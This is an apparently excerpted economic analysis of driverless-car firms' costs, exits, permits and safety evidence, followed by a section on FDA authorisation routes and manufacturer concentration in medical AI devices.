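Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. It lost $3.8 billion in the four years to the end of 2021 and $4.6 billion in the next two, so its average yearly loss more than doubled. This fits the first view's prediction that spending stays high after launch. But Cruise was also hiring, moving into new cities and developing a shuttle without a steering wheel, and it would have had some of those costs even if rare cases had been cheap to handle.

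If the $3.8 billion is treated as the cost of entry, the square-root formula gives a rough idea of how many such firms a market could support. Customers would have to spend $15 billion over the period in which firms recover their money for two firms to survive, $34 billion for three and $380 billion for ten. A $10 billion market would therefore have room for only one firm, but the cost of entry would not rule out several in a market as large as Waymo's investors seem to expect.

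In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and California suspended the company's permits. General Motors went on funding Cruise for another 14 months. It stopped in December 2024, citing growing competition among robotaxi companies and the time and money needed to expand the business, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. It moved Cruise's engineers to its driver-assistance system, which a person supervises, so it kept using some of what it had paid for after giving up autonomous deployment.

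### Argo AI, Uber and Apple

Ford pledged $1 billion to Argo AI in 2017. Volkswagen later added $1 billion in cash and its own self-driving unit, which the companies valued at $1.6 billion. In May 2022, Argo began driving in Miami and Austin with no one behind the wheel and employees as passengers. It closed five months later. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and said Argo had been unable to attract new investors. Ford moved its spending to driver assistance, as General Motors did two years later. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were "a long way off" and that Ford would not necessarily have to develop the technology itself.

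Uber disclosed that it spent $230 million in 2016, $384 million in 2017 and $457 million in 2018 on research into self-driving cars and a few smaller projects. The 2018 figure was about 30% of its research budget. In 2019 Toyota, its supplier Denso and the investment firm SoftBank put $1 billion into the self-driving unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion. Uber never offered the public a driverless ride, and in December 2020 it agreed to hand the unit to Aurora and invest $400 million in Aurora in return for a stake of about 26%. Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, argued that the combined team would get the technology to market sooner.

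In January 2024, Bloomberg reported that Apple had scaled back its planned car from self-driving to driver assistance. A month later, Bloomberg reported that Apple was ending the project, which had nearly 2,000 staff, and moving many of them to generative AI. Apple never announced a car, published a budget or explained why it stopped.

The companies that quit recovered part of the value of their engineering, so it was not entirely a sunk cost. Uber exchanged its driverless-car unit for shares, and the two carmakers kept engineers whose work they could use in ordinary cars. Each recovery depended on another firm or department still wanting the technology.

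### Zoox and the missing steering wheel

Zoox raised about $1 billion from investors, who valued it at $3.2 billion in 2018. Amazon bought it two years later, reportedly for $1.2 billion or slightly more. Amazon has not published what it spends on Zoox since then, so outsiders cannot say what the driverless service cost to build.

Zoox carried members of the public without a driver for months before it could charge them. It had to wait because its vehicle has no steering wheel or brake pedal and so does not meet federal standards written for cars with drivers. In August 2025 regulators let Zoox demonstrate the vehicle on public roads, but not sell rides in it. They allowed it to charge from July 2026, with a limit of 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to Inland News Today's *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026). As the third view would predict, this barrier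 had little to do with rare cases. Waymo avoided it by fitting its system to ordinary cars.

By late November 2026 Zoox had a paid service in Las Vegas and a programme for early riders in San Francisco. According to Hall (2026), in *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*, it carried only employees and their families and friends in Los Angeles. Zoox plans to open a waiting list there in 2027. It has worked on driverless cars for 12 years, six of them under Amazon, and its service is still much smaller than Waymo's.

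### How much of the money went on proof

None of the six developers has published what it spent on proving its system safe. Accounts usually group spending by type, such as wages, computing and depreciation on vehicles, rather than by purpose. Even full internal accounts might not isolate that spending, because the same test mile can both reveal a fault and add to the evidence that the system is safe.

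Some limits are still possible:

- **Before launch.** Google's $1.1 billion and Uber's $1.07 billion went almost entirely on engineering, proof and test vehicles. Neither had a driverless service to run, so fallback costs for driverless passengers were zero.
- **After launch.** Cruise's later losses combine all three kinds of cost with fleet purchases and ordinary taxi expenses such as cleaning and charging. The published figures do not allow a split.
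- **Test driving.** All developers together drove about 4 million autonomous test miles in California in 2024, according to Movemnt. Even at an assumed $10 a mile, that would have cost $40 million, or 1.5% of what Cruise alone lost the year before.

Driving the test miles was therefore a small expense in California. Proving safety could still have been expensive, since it also includes simulation, test tracks, data analysis and the staff who write the safety case. None of the six firms tried to prove a low death rate by driving hundreds of millions of miles before launch, which would have cost much more.

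The estimates for the whole industry also don't separate spending on rare cases from companies' other spending. Casado and Wang give a figure of $75 billion, and Moavenzadeh cites $100 billion from an October 2022 magazine cover.

### Counting the firms with permission

California has two regulators for robotaxis. The DMV decides whether a company's cars may drive on public roads, and where and under what conditions. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may charge passengers. For driverless service, the CPUC requires a DMV deployment permit, insurance and a plan for protecting passengers, according to *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026).

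The number of firms with permission to charge for driverless rides has never stayed above one for long:

| Date | Firms | Which |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 0 | |
| End of 2022 | 1 | Cruise |
| End of 2023 | 1 | Waymo |
| End of 2024 | 1 | Waymo |
| End of 2025 | 1 | Waymo |
| August 2026 | 1 | Waymo |

California had two firms offering paid driverless rides for about eleven weeks in 2023, between Waymo's approval on August 10 and Cruise's suspension in October. Waymo has been the only one since, giving the market a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of 10,000, the highest possible. The index overstates Waymo's power over prices, because passengers can still call a car with a human driver.

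Only Cruise and Waymo had ever applied to the CPUC by February 2026, according to its *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*, so the CPUC did not produce this result by rejecting other firms. Cruise waited seven months for its first approval and Waymo eight. The startup in the earlier example, which spends $3 million a month, would need $24 million to survive an eight-month wait. That is a serious expense for a startup, but a tiny fraction of what Cruise lost before it launched.

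Other firms are at earlier stages. In August 2026 Zoox could carry passengers in San Francisco without a driver but not charge them, and the Chinese developer WeRide had a similar permit that excluded the general public, according to Road to Autonomy. The number of companies allowed to test in California with a safety driver fell by more than half between 2019 and 2025, while the number allowed to test without one rose. In 2019, 65 companies could test with a safety driver and one could test without, according to Automotive Fleet. In March 2025 the California DMV listed 30 companies that could test with a safety driver and six that could test without.

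The DMV's count of deployment permits is a poor measure of robotaxi competition. The DMV listed three firms in March 2025, but Mercedes-Benz's permit was only for daytime freeway driving at up to 40 miles an hour, in cars it sells to drivers, and Nuro's was for slow vehicles in two counties.

Texas began requiring state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles only on May 28, 2026, according to TxDMV (2026). If permission were the main barrier, Texas should have had many more operators than California before then. In February 2026, 16 companies, several of which make trucks, had plans on file in Texas telling emergency crews how to deal with their vehicles, according to Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* lists only three companies as deployed: Waymo, Zoox and Tesla. That is more than California's one, so California's rules may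 keep some firms out, but most of the 16 must lack something besides a permit.

Robotaxi fleets in Texas varied widely in size. In May 2026 Waymo had 577 vehicles, Avride 317, Nuro 47, Tesla 42 and Zoox 35, according to Parameter. If those were all the robotaxis in the state, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration would be about 4,230, well above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. The counts include vehicles still in testing and are already out of date. By late November, Texas had 1,107 of Tesla's new Cybercabs on its register, although riders had spotted only 518 of them (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*).

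The number of operators across the country is growing slowly, so the six pioneers' history does not mean that the market will stay with one firm. In 2020, only Waymo had a paid driverless service open to the public. Cruise joined it in 2022 and left in 2023. Moavenzadeh's map for early 2026 shows four firms with driverless deployments (Waymo, Zoox, Tesla and May Mobility), though Zoox could not yet charge for rides. In August, Nevada approved three companies for paid service around Las Vegas, with first-year limits of 5,000 vehicles for Tesla and 1,000 each for Waymo and Uber's subsidiary Aviari, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026).

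### Why four of the six stopped

The firms that quit had made slow progress, which is evidence that driverless cars were very hard to build. Apple worked for about ten years, Uber for five and Argo for six, and none of them reached a paid driverless service. Farley's comment and Apple's lowered aim suggest that full autonomy looked further away than the companies had expected. But the difficulty may not have come from rare cases. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators found that the software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, which people do every day.

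That crash and Cruise's loss of its permits after the 2023 collision both point to poor management. Cruise's loss of its permits involved its dealings with regulators as well as the car's behaviour. Poor management explains less about Argo, which had no comparable scandal.

The cost of capital explains Argo's exit better than the others. Argo needed new investors in 2022, when American interest rates had risen from near zero to above 3% within a year. Uber sold its unit while rates were still near zero, although the pandemic had cut its ride business and it had promised investors a profit. Apple had plenty of cash. In October 2024, two months before General Motors gave up on Cruise, Waymo raised $5.6 billion with rates close to 5%. Investors were still willing to fund driverless cars, but they preferred Waymo, the leader.

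The parent companies' priorities account for more of the pattern. A loss matters less to a parent with larger profits:

| Parent | Self-driving loss or spending | Compared with the parent's operating profit |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors, 2023 | $2.7 billion | 22% |
| Alphabet, third quarter of 2026 | At most $2.05 billion | 5% |
| Apple, yearly average | About $1 billion | About 1% |

The first two rows support the view that deployment goes to the richest firms. Cruise used up a large share of what General Motors earned from cars, while Alphabet could absorb Waymo's losses without much trouble. The Apple row shows that wealth is not enough. Apple could have paid for its project indefinitely, but it had no taxi service to protect and no driverless product close to sale, so it moved its engineers to generative AI when that work became more urgent.

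Alphabet could also have quit. In November 2022, less than three weeks after Argo closed, the investor Christopher Hohn wrote to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "enthusiasm for self-driving cars has collapsed", and cited the exits of Ford and Volkswagen. Pichai kept Waymo going. At the time, Cruise had permission to charge for driverless rides in California, but Waymo did not yet have it.

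## Whether later driverless-car firms pay less

Tesla, Baidu, Pony AI and WeRide all run robotaxis, and Aurora runs driverless trucks. If firms can copy the leaders, buy a system or stick to easier roads, some of these companies should have deployed vehicles about as safe as Waymo's or Cruise's for far less money.

Most of these firms did not start much later than the American pioneers. Baidu began work on driverless cars in 2013. Pony AI and Argo AI were both founded in 2016. WeRide, Aurora and the British developer Wayve followed in 2017. But they could hire people who had learned at another firm's expense. Aurora's co-founder Chris Urmson had led Google's self-driving car project, and the founders of Pony AI and WeRide had worked at Baidu.

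The table compares their positions in the second half of 2026, with Waymo in the first row. "Missing" does not necessarily mean that the firm refuses to publish the figure.

| Firm | Spending | Vehicles | Miles | Safety evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About $27 billion of equity raised since 2020 | 4,000 | 271 million driverless | Crash rates compared with human drivers |
| Tesla | Missing | Over 1,300, some supervised | Over 1 million driverless by early September | Weekly mileage; comparable crash rate missing |
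| Baidu | Missing | Missing | 242 million autonomous; driverless share missing | Chief executive's claim |
| Pony AI | $60 million on research in a quarter; total missing | 2,768 | Missing | Insurance premiums |
| WeRide | $69 million on research in a quarter; total missing | Over 2,300 robotaxis | Missing | Missing |
| Aurora | $225 million of operating cash in a quarter; total missing | 200 driverless trucks planned by year-end | 440,000 by June | Crash rate missing |
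| Wayve | $1.05 billion raised in 2024; total missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Nvidia | Missing | Sells to vehicle makers | Missing | Missing |

Quarterly spending gives a rough idea of the missing totals. Pony AI spent $60.1 million on research in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as a year earlier, according to its *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Ten years at that rate would come to $2.4 billion. The same calculation gives $2.5 billion over nine years for WeRide, but its research spending rose by 47% in the past year, so the true total must be well below that. Cruise lost $3.8 billion in the four years to the end of 2021. The consultancy BCG writes that some firms had to invest more than $10 billion in research before their commercial launch.

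Under the square-root formula, cutting the cost of entry from $3.8 billion to $2.4 billion makes room for only one more firm, whether the market is worth $10 billion (two firms instead of one) or $100 billion (six instead of five). Copying also doesn't account for the whole saving. BCG estimates that robotaxis cost 30% to 50% less to operate in China because technology and service workers are cheaper there, and engineers' wages are probably lower too.

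### Tesla's customers supply the miles

Tesla can find rare cases without paying test drivers, because owners of its ordinary cars pay for a driver-assistance system that they supervise, and the cars send recordings back to the company. By 2025 owners had driven billions of miles with the system, and a situation that arises once in a million miles comes up about a thousand times in every billion. Tesla's cars also rely on cameras instead of lidar, the laser sensor that Waymo's cars use to measure distance. In 2024 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promised that the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, would cost less than $30,000.

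Recordings from owners' cars lower the cost of engineering a driverless car more than the cost of proving it safe. A recording can show that an owner took over, but not whether the car would have crashed otherwise.

Tesla's robotaxi service began in June 2025 with 10 to 12 supervised cars, according to Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. More than a year later, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported only that the Austin fleet appeared to be fully autonomous. Driverless mileage then rose from 380,000 miles in late July 2026 to over one million by September 3, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*.

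In the week ending October 18, Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin with no safety monitor aboard. Musk said the race with Waymo there "was never a real contest". Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that Musk was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's weekly average of 406,000 miles from April to June. Across all cities, Tesla drove 558,000 miles in its best week, while Waymo averaged 3.9 million a week.

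Tesla's service covered eight cities in Texas, Florida and California by November 3, according to 界面新闻's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营* (2026), but not all of its cars run empty between passengers. At 1,000 miles per car per week, 558,000 miles would take about 560 cars, a rough estimate for October because Tesla's cars may drive more or less than Waymo's. Kothari cites a crowd-sourced count of over 1,300 cars in the whole fleet by early December, most of them in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser.

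On December 2, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles but didn't make clear whether that included supervised driving. If its driverless miles never exceeded 558,000 a week before mid-October, Tesla had driven at most about 4.6 million of them by that point. To reach 10 million without supervised miles, it would have needed to average at least about 840,000 a week from mid-October until the announcement. Tesla's fleet was growing fast and might have done this, but the total probably includes some supervised miles.

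Tesla has driven too few driverless miles to support much of a conclusion about severe crashes. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have a crash with serious or fatal injuries about once every 4.7 million miles, so they would have had about one over the 4.6 million driverless miles Tesla had covered by mid-October. Tesla would need about 14 million miles without such a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars were no worse than human drivers. Milder crashes could give an answer sooner, because human drivers would have had about 17 injury crashes over Tesla's mileage, enough to reveal an improvement as large as Waymo's. Tesla's weekly safety report now gives the mileage needed for this comparison. When IIHS compared the companies, only Waymo published its mileage.

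Some of Tesla's savings may also come from employing fewer people. In a wrongful-termination lawsuit, Javier Medrano, a former manager in its test programme, alleges severe understaffing in Houston (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*). No court has yet ruled on the claim, and Medrano has a stake in the outcome.

Tesla launched early with supervisors and later removed them from hundreds of cars. It is not known whether those cars are as reliable as Waymo's. A startup could not easily do the same, because it would first have to sell millions of cars.

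### Cheaper cars in China

Baidu's current robotaxi, the RT6, cost 204,600 yuan (about $30,000) when the company presented it in 2024, 60% less than the previous model. This price is little more than a third of the $83,000 per car that Uber's robotaxi budget implies. By October 2026 Baidu was testing or operating in 30 cities. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, reports 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, or about 1.6 million miles a week. This is two-fifths of Waymo's driverless mileage, though Baidu's figure may include driving with staff aboard.

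In August 2025 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said that its cars in Wuhan had broken even individually, meaning that a car's fares cover its direct running costs but not the company's research. At the end of March 2026, many of the cars stopped abnormally, and paid service halted across the city. Some districts reopened after months of corrections, and in November Baidu was still running road tests in one part of Wuhan to prepare for a gradual return, according to 虎嗅's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026). Regulators told other robotaxi firms to check their systems, and several expanded more slowly afterwards. So although one firm's research can lower its rivals' costs, its failures can raise them.

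In November Li said robotaxis were about ten times as safe as human drivers, according to 凤凰网's *李彦宏：自动驾驶安全性约为人类司机10倍* (2026). That would add one nine of reliability. Checking the claim would require the kind of data that Waymo publishes.

Pony AI's insurance costs are better evidence, though indirect. Pony AI says that after its latest renewal, insuring one of its newest robotaxis cost about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50% in 2025. Insurers lose money if they charge too little, so they have a reason to judge the risk carefully. But premiums also depend on repair costs, the extent of the cover and how much the insurer wants the business, so they cannot show whether Pony AI's cars are as safe as Waymo's, whose injury claims were 92% below those of human drivers in the Swiss Re study.

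The parts in Pony AI's latest self-driving kit also cost 70% less than those in the previous one, and its cars in Guangzhou and Shenzhen now cover their own running costs, according to 虎嗅's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026). Those running costs exclude research, launches in new cities and expansion abroad. In the third quarter, the company spent about $21,700 on research per robotaxi and took in $6,400 per robotaxi in robotaxi revenue, including sales of vehicles to partners. Some of the research was for trucks, but the company still needs many more vehicles to spread its costs over.

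WeRide reports that its Guangzhou robotaxis also cover their own costs. Each averages 21 rides a day, according to WeRide's *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), slightly more than the 19 Waymo's cars averaged in February. Over 90% of WeRide's robotaxi revenue comes from abroad, where local partners buy and run the fleets while WeRide supplies the technology and remote support. It had about 600 robotaxis in the Middle East by the end of October.

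### How small the later firms are

Tesla and Baidu are large companies with income from other businesses. Baidu's revenue in the third quarter was 30.8 billion yuan, or about $4.6 billion. Pony AI and WeRide are much smaller, but both are listed in New York and Hong Kong and can raise sums that few startups could.

Pony AI had $1.15 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of September. It used $78 million that quarter, including capital spending, so the money would last almost four years at that rate. WeRide's finance chief expects its money to last more than four years. But its cash and short-term investments fell from 7.13 billion yuan to 4.66 billion in nine months, according to 凤凰网's *文远知行2026年第三季度收入增长88%，为何经调整亏损扩大了22%？* (2026). At that pace they would run out in about 17 months, so the forecast depends on WeRide earning more, spending less or having made one-off payments in 2026.

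Pony AI could find it difficult to raise more money. Its shares lost about three-quarters of their value between the end of 2025 and mid-November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *昔日明星科技股，跌掉四分之三* (2026). In 2022, when investors were abandoning the industry, Pony AI's chief executive told staff that the main aim was to survive. Trucks helped it survive, bringing in 54% of its revenue in 2024, compared with 10% from robotaxis.

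### Systems that other firms can buy

Wayve and Nvidia sell driving systems instead of running large taxi fleets. Wayve raised $1.05 billion in 2024 from investors led by SoftBank. Its software learns to drive mainly from recorded driving and does not need a premade detailed map of each city. In 2025 Nissan announced that it would use Wayve's software in a driver-assistance system from its 2027 financial year.

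Nvidia sells computers and driving software to vehicle makers. In January 2026 it also released driving models, simulation software and data that other developers can adapt. These can save a newcomer a lot of engineering work, but the newcomer still has to prove that its finished vehicle is safe.

Selling a system also makes the builder depend on its customers' plans. Pony AI left the driver-assistance business in 2024, partly because a carmaker's model that was due to use its system never reached mass production, according to 虎嗅. WeRide has stayed in that business and delivered more than 100,000 systems for supervised driving. The revenue can help pay for research, but those deliveries do not prove that WeRide's robotaxis are safe with nobody at the wheel.

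The Chinese robotaxi firms now sell autonomous systems in a similar way. Pony AI's partners buy the cars and pay licence fees over each car's working life. Pony AI and Uber plan to deploy more than 2,000 robotaxis in five European cities, according to 杨 (2026), in *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%*. According to the article, partners have committed to over 4,000 vehicles in total, but Pony AI says the agreements for these vehicles are still under negotiation. Uber also works with WeRide in Madrid and with Baidu in London, so passengers in Europe could end up using one dominant app to book cars that run on several competing driving systems.

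### Driverless trucks on fixed routes

A truck driving between two depots uses far fewer kinds of road than a taxi. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, writes that trucking looks easy to automate because it is mostly highway driving on a known route. Casado and Wang treated trucking as an exception to their argument.

Aurora's accounts do not show a large saving. In the second quarter of 2026 it used $225 million of operating cash and earned $2 million in revenue, according to 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). Pony AI, whose robotaxis drive through crowded Chinese cities, used $60.5 million in the third quarter. The country where a firm employs its engineers may affect its costs more than how wide its operating domain is. A truck's sensors must also recognise wrecks and debris from farther away than a car's, because a loaded truck needs much more distance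 to stop.

Aurora had driven 440,000 miles by June. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it takes 275 million miles, about 600 times as many, to show a death rate no higher than human drivers'. Their figure covers all road vehicles, and one for trucks would differ, but not by nearly enough to close the gap.

Aurora hopes to recover its costs by selling its system to haulage firms. It aims to earn over $2 a mile when it runs the truck itself, and over 85 cents when the customer buys and runs it. It will start moving customers to the second arrangement in 2027. At 85 cents a mile, a truck that covers an assumed 200,000 miles a year would bring in $170,000. Aurora would need about 5,300 such trucks to match its current cash use of $900 million a year, before paying to support them. Aurora plans to have 200 driverless trucks on the road by the end of 2026. Roush, which fits the system to trucks,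 aims to reach a production rate of 1,000 a year by then, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

Aurora has rivals. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reports that Volvo and its partners have launched a service in Texas, and that the developer Kodiak is giving priority to highways. Both the first and second views predict several firms in a narrow use. However, Paxton calls the industry of the early 2020s a graveyard of failed startups and research projects, so a narrow operating domain did not make survival easy.

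### What one more city costs

If rare cases differed greatly from place to place, each new city would cost nearly as much as the first. BCG estimates that starting commercial service in a new American city takes up to two years and $15 million to $30 million. Most of the money goes to software, connectivity, mapping and adapting the system to local streets. BCG expects the cost to fall by about half over the next decade.

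Entering 15 cities at $30 million each would cost $450 million. That is less than 5% of the $10 billion that some firms spent on research before launching, but nearly a fifth of the $2.4 billion that Pony AI may have spent. Local costs therefore matter more to a firm that developed its system cheaply. Rare cases can account for only part of these local costs, since a firm would need mapping and a data network even in a city without any rare cases.

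Approvals and infrastructure take longer than preparing the cars. BCG estimates that getting permission to run without a safety driver takes about two years, and that setting up charging, parking and service staff can take as long. Mapping, testing and the final launch take between six and 18 months, with some overlap.

Recent entries into Europe have been fairly quick:

| City | Firm | First steps | Driverless service |
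|---|---|---|---|
| Zagreb | Pony AI | Ride service from April 2026 | Trial with invited passengers from September 2026 |
| Madrid | WeRide | Announced in June 2026, testing licence in September, service planned by year-end | Date missing |
| London | Baidu | Tests with safety staff from July 2026 | Planned for 2027 |

The Madrid dates come from Monika's *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026* (2026), and the London dates from EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026). In Zagreb, Pony AI went from its first rides to a driverless trial in five months, although it must have prepared before April. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix 11 years after its project started. Much of what a developer learns in one city evidently applies in the next.

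Pony AI's cars had driven only about 124,000 miles in Zagreb by the end of October. Human drivers would average about half an injury crash over that distance, at the rate in Waymo's American benchmark. The company therefore could not have judged from its local crash record that the cars were ready to drive alone, and must have relied on experience elsewhere and on simulation. Its technology chief says practising varied traffic situations in simulation helps the system handle rare cases and lets the firm enter new places faster. Baidu is also using a simulated road environment to train its cars for use abroad, according to Reuters' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026).

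A driverless-car firm may find it harder to make money in a new city than to drive there. 虎嗅 argues that Baidu can carry its technology from Wuhan to other cities, but must build dense demand, get permits and set up maintenance again in each one. Baidu's driverless orders in Shenzhen rose by about 170% in a quarter, but outsiders don't know how many cars served those orders, so they can't tell whether each car became busier or Baidu added more cars.

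BCG estimates that an operator needs 15,000 to 20,000 vehicles across 10 to 15 cities to break even. At $83,000 each, the vehicles would cost $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion. At the RT6's price, they would cost about $450 million to $600 million, still more than the $150 million to $450 million needed to enter the cities. BCG assumes that operators add only 250 to 300 cars a year once they are established in a city. Tesla registered 285 Cybercabs in Texas on one day in November, according to Hale, though registered cars are not necessarily in service.

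## Medical AI: many authorised makers, few autonomous products

Hundreds of firms have permission to sell medical AI in the United States, but a clinician reviews the output of almost all their products. A few work without that review. Small firms built the first of these, for tasks much narrower than driving a taxi around a city.

### Three routes to the market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices firms may sell, and it treats most software that helps diagnose disease as a device. A firm applies by one of three routes, depending on the device's risk and whether a similar device is already on sale. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) sets out what each route requires.

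Most firms seek 510(k) clearance. They must show that their device has the same intended use as one already on sale, called the predicate, and that any technical differences raise no new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness. Showing this often takes little clinical testing.

De Novo classification covers low- to moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The firm must give reasonable assurance that its device is safe and effective, and the FDA can set conditions on how firms test such devices.

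Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices. It typically requires clinical evidence about the device itself.

The fees in the table apply from October 2026 to September 2027 and come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*. The number of AI devices comes from *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026). The waiting times are for AI devices authorised between April and June 2026 and come from *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), a review by the consultancy Innolitics.

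| Route | Standard fee | Small-business fee | AI devices, 1995–2025 | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 | 1,376 | Median of 170.5 days for ordinary applications |
| De Novo | $191,020 | $47,755 | 37 | 328 and 485 days (two devices) |
| Premarket approval | $636,732 | $159,183 | 17 | No AI devices that quarter |

A firm qualifies for the lower fee if it and its affiliates took in less than $100 million in the last tax year, according to Lachman Consultants (2025). A firm with revenue of up to $30 million can also have the fee for its first premarket approval waived, according to MedDeviceGuide's *FDA User Fees 2026*.

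Waiting for a review can cost far more than the fee. The startup in the earlier example, which spends $3 million a month, would spend about $17 million during a typical 510(k) review. It would have spent $32 million and $48 million during the two De Novo reviews.

Later firms can use a De Novo device as the predicate for their own, which lets them take the cheaper and faster 510(k) route. Developers can search the FDA's list of AI devices for a suitable predicate (Lenz, 2025, *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*). The first firm's work therefore spills over to later firms, though they may still have to do their own tests. One of the two De Novo devices in the table helps neurologists tell Parkinson's disease from similar conditions, and any later device of that kind must also prove its accuracy against a clinically relevant standard.

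A firm that changes its software after authorisation may have to apply again. It can avoid some of these applications by submitting a predetermined change control plan in advance. The plan lists the changes the firm expects to make and explains how it will test them and assess their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the firm can make those changes without a new application. This lowers the part of proof cost that recurs with each update.

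In 2025, 30 of the 295 AI devices that IntuitionLabs' source counted had such a plan. In the second quarter of 2026, 12 of the 86 devices that the FDA authorised had one, although 11 of those 12 went through an ordinary 510(k) review. For some other changes, firms can use a shorter version of the 510(k), which took a median of 29 days. One firm used it to extend a brain-scan program to adolescents.

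### Who holds the authorisations

Lee and Youn studied all 1,430 AI devices on the FDA's list with decisions up to the end of 2025. They found 576 manufacturers and sorted them into four types:

| Type of firm | Firms | Devices | Share of devices | Devices per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups | 474 | 928 | 64.9% | 2.0 |
| Large incumbents | 70 | 385 | 26.9% | 5.5 |
| Other small and medium-sized firms | 27 | 104 | 7.3% | 3.9 |
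| Technology companies | 5 | 13 | 0.9% | 2.6 |

A start-up in this study is a firm founded in 2010 or later that is still at an early stage or has not yet sold shares to the public. Such a firm can be rich; Aidoc, whose software flags urgent scans, recently raised $150 million. Lee and Youn classified many of the smallest makers by founding year and name alone, so the split between start-ups and other firms is approximate. Each authorisation counts as a device, so a product and its new version can count as two.

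The study also reports a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of how far devices cluster in particular medical specialties. It fell from 0.738 in 2020–2022 to 0.612 in 2023–2025, or from 7,380 to 6,120 on the scale used above. The index is high because radiology accounts for most of the devices. It could easily mislead readers about concentration among manufacturers, since it would be just as high if every device came from a different firm.

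The number of firms depends on whether researchers count subsidiaries separately. Golshani and colleagues found 740 companies behind the same 1,430 devices, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Of these, 502 had one device each, and the top 13 had 247 in total. But GE HealthCare, Siemens Healthineers and Philips alone had 259 at the end of 2025, including those of firms they had bought, so Golshani and colleagues probably counted many subsidiaries as separate companies.

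The FDA's list had grown to 1,614 devices by September 2026. RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors* gives the leading makers' totals up to the end of March, when the list had 1,524:

| Maker | Authorisations | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| GE HealthCare | 130 | 8.5% |
| Siemens Healthineers | 95 | 6.2% |
| Philips | 58 | 3.8% |
| Canon | 48 | 3.1% |
| United Imaging | 40 | 2.6% |
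| Aidoc | 33 | 2.2% |
| DeepHealth | 29 | 1.9% |
| Samsung | 21 | 1.4% |
| Rapid.ai | 20 | 1.3% |
| Hyperfine | 13 | 0.9% |
| All others | 1,037 | 68.0% |

These totals limit how high or low a firm-level concentration index can be. The squared percentage shares of the top ten firms add up to 156. No other firm can have more than Hyperfine's 13 devices, so the rest can add at most 58, and the index lies between about 160 and 214. If the ranking covers only radiology, the right total is 1,164 devices and the index could be as high as 330. Even that is far below the American threshold for a moderately concentrated market.

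The top five makers' share of authorised devices was 24% in both May 2024 and March 2026. In May 2024 they had 214 authorisations, according to Radiology Business' *GE HealthCare leads with 72 AI-enabled devices*, and the list had 882 devices.

Authorisations are a poor guide to sales, however. A firm with one popular program may serve more patients than a firm with 20 that hospitals seldom use. The devices also belong to many separate markets, since a hospital that wants to detect strokes cannot use a program that measures bone density. Fortune (2024) reported that only three companies held authorisations for AI eye exams for diabetic retinopathy in March 2024. With three firms, the index for that market could not have been below 3,333.

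### The evidence behind a clearance

Many of these products reached the market with little published evidence. *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices* (Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues) reviews the public summaries for 1,016 devices. Fewer than one in five summaries mentioned prospective validation, in which researchers test a device on new patients instead of old records. About 16% gave no details of the AI. The paper also cites a study which found that as many as a third of the predicates, the earlier devices to which makers compare new ones to get them cleared, did not use AI.

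IntuitionLabs cites a review of 691 devices that found reports of a randomised trial for 1.6% of them and of effects on patients' health for fewer than 1%. Manufacturers recalled 5.8% of the devices, mostly because of software defects. The public summaries leave out much of what firms submit, so the FDA may have seen better evidence than outside researchers could find.

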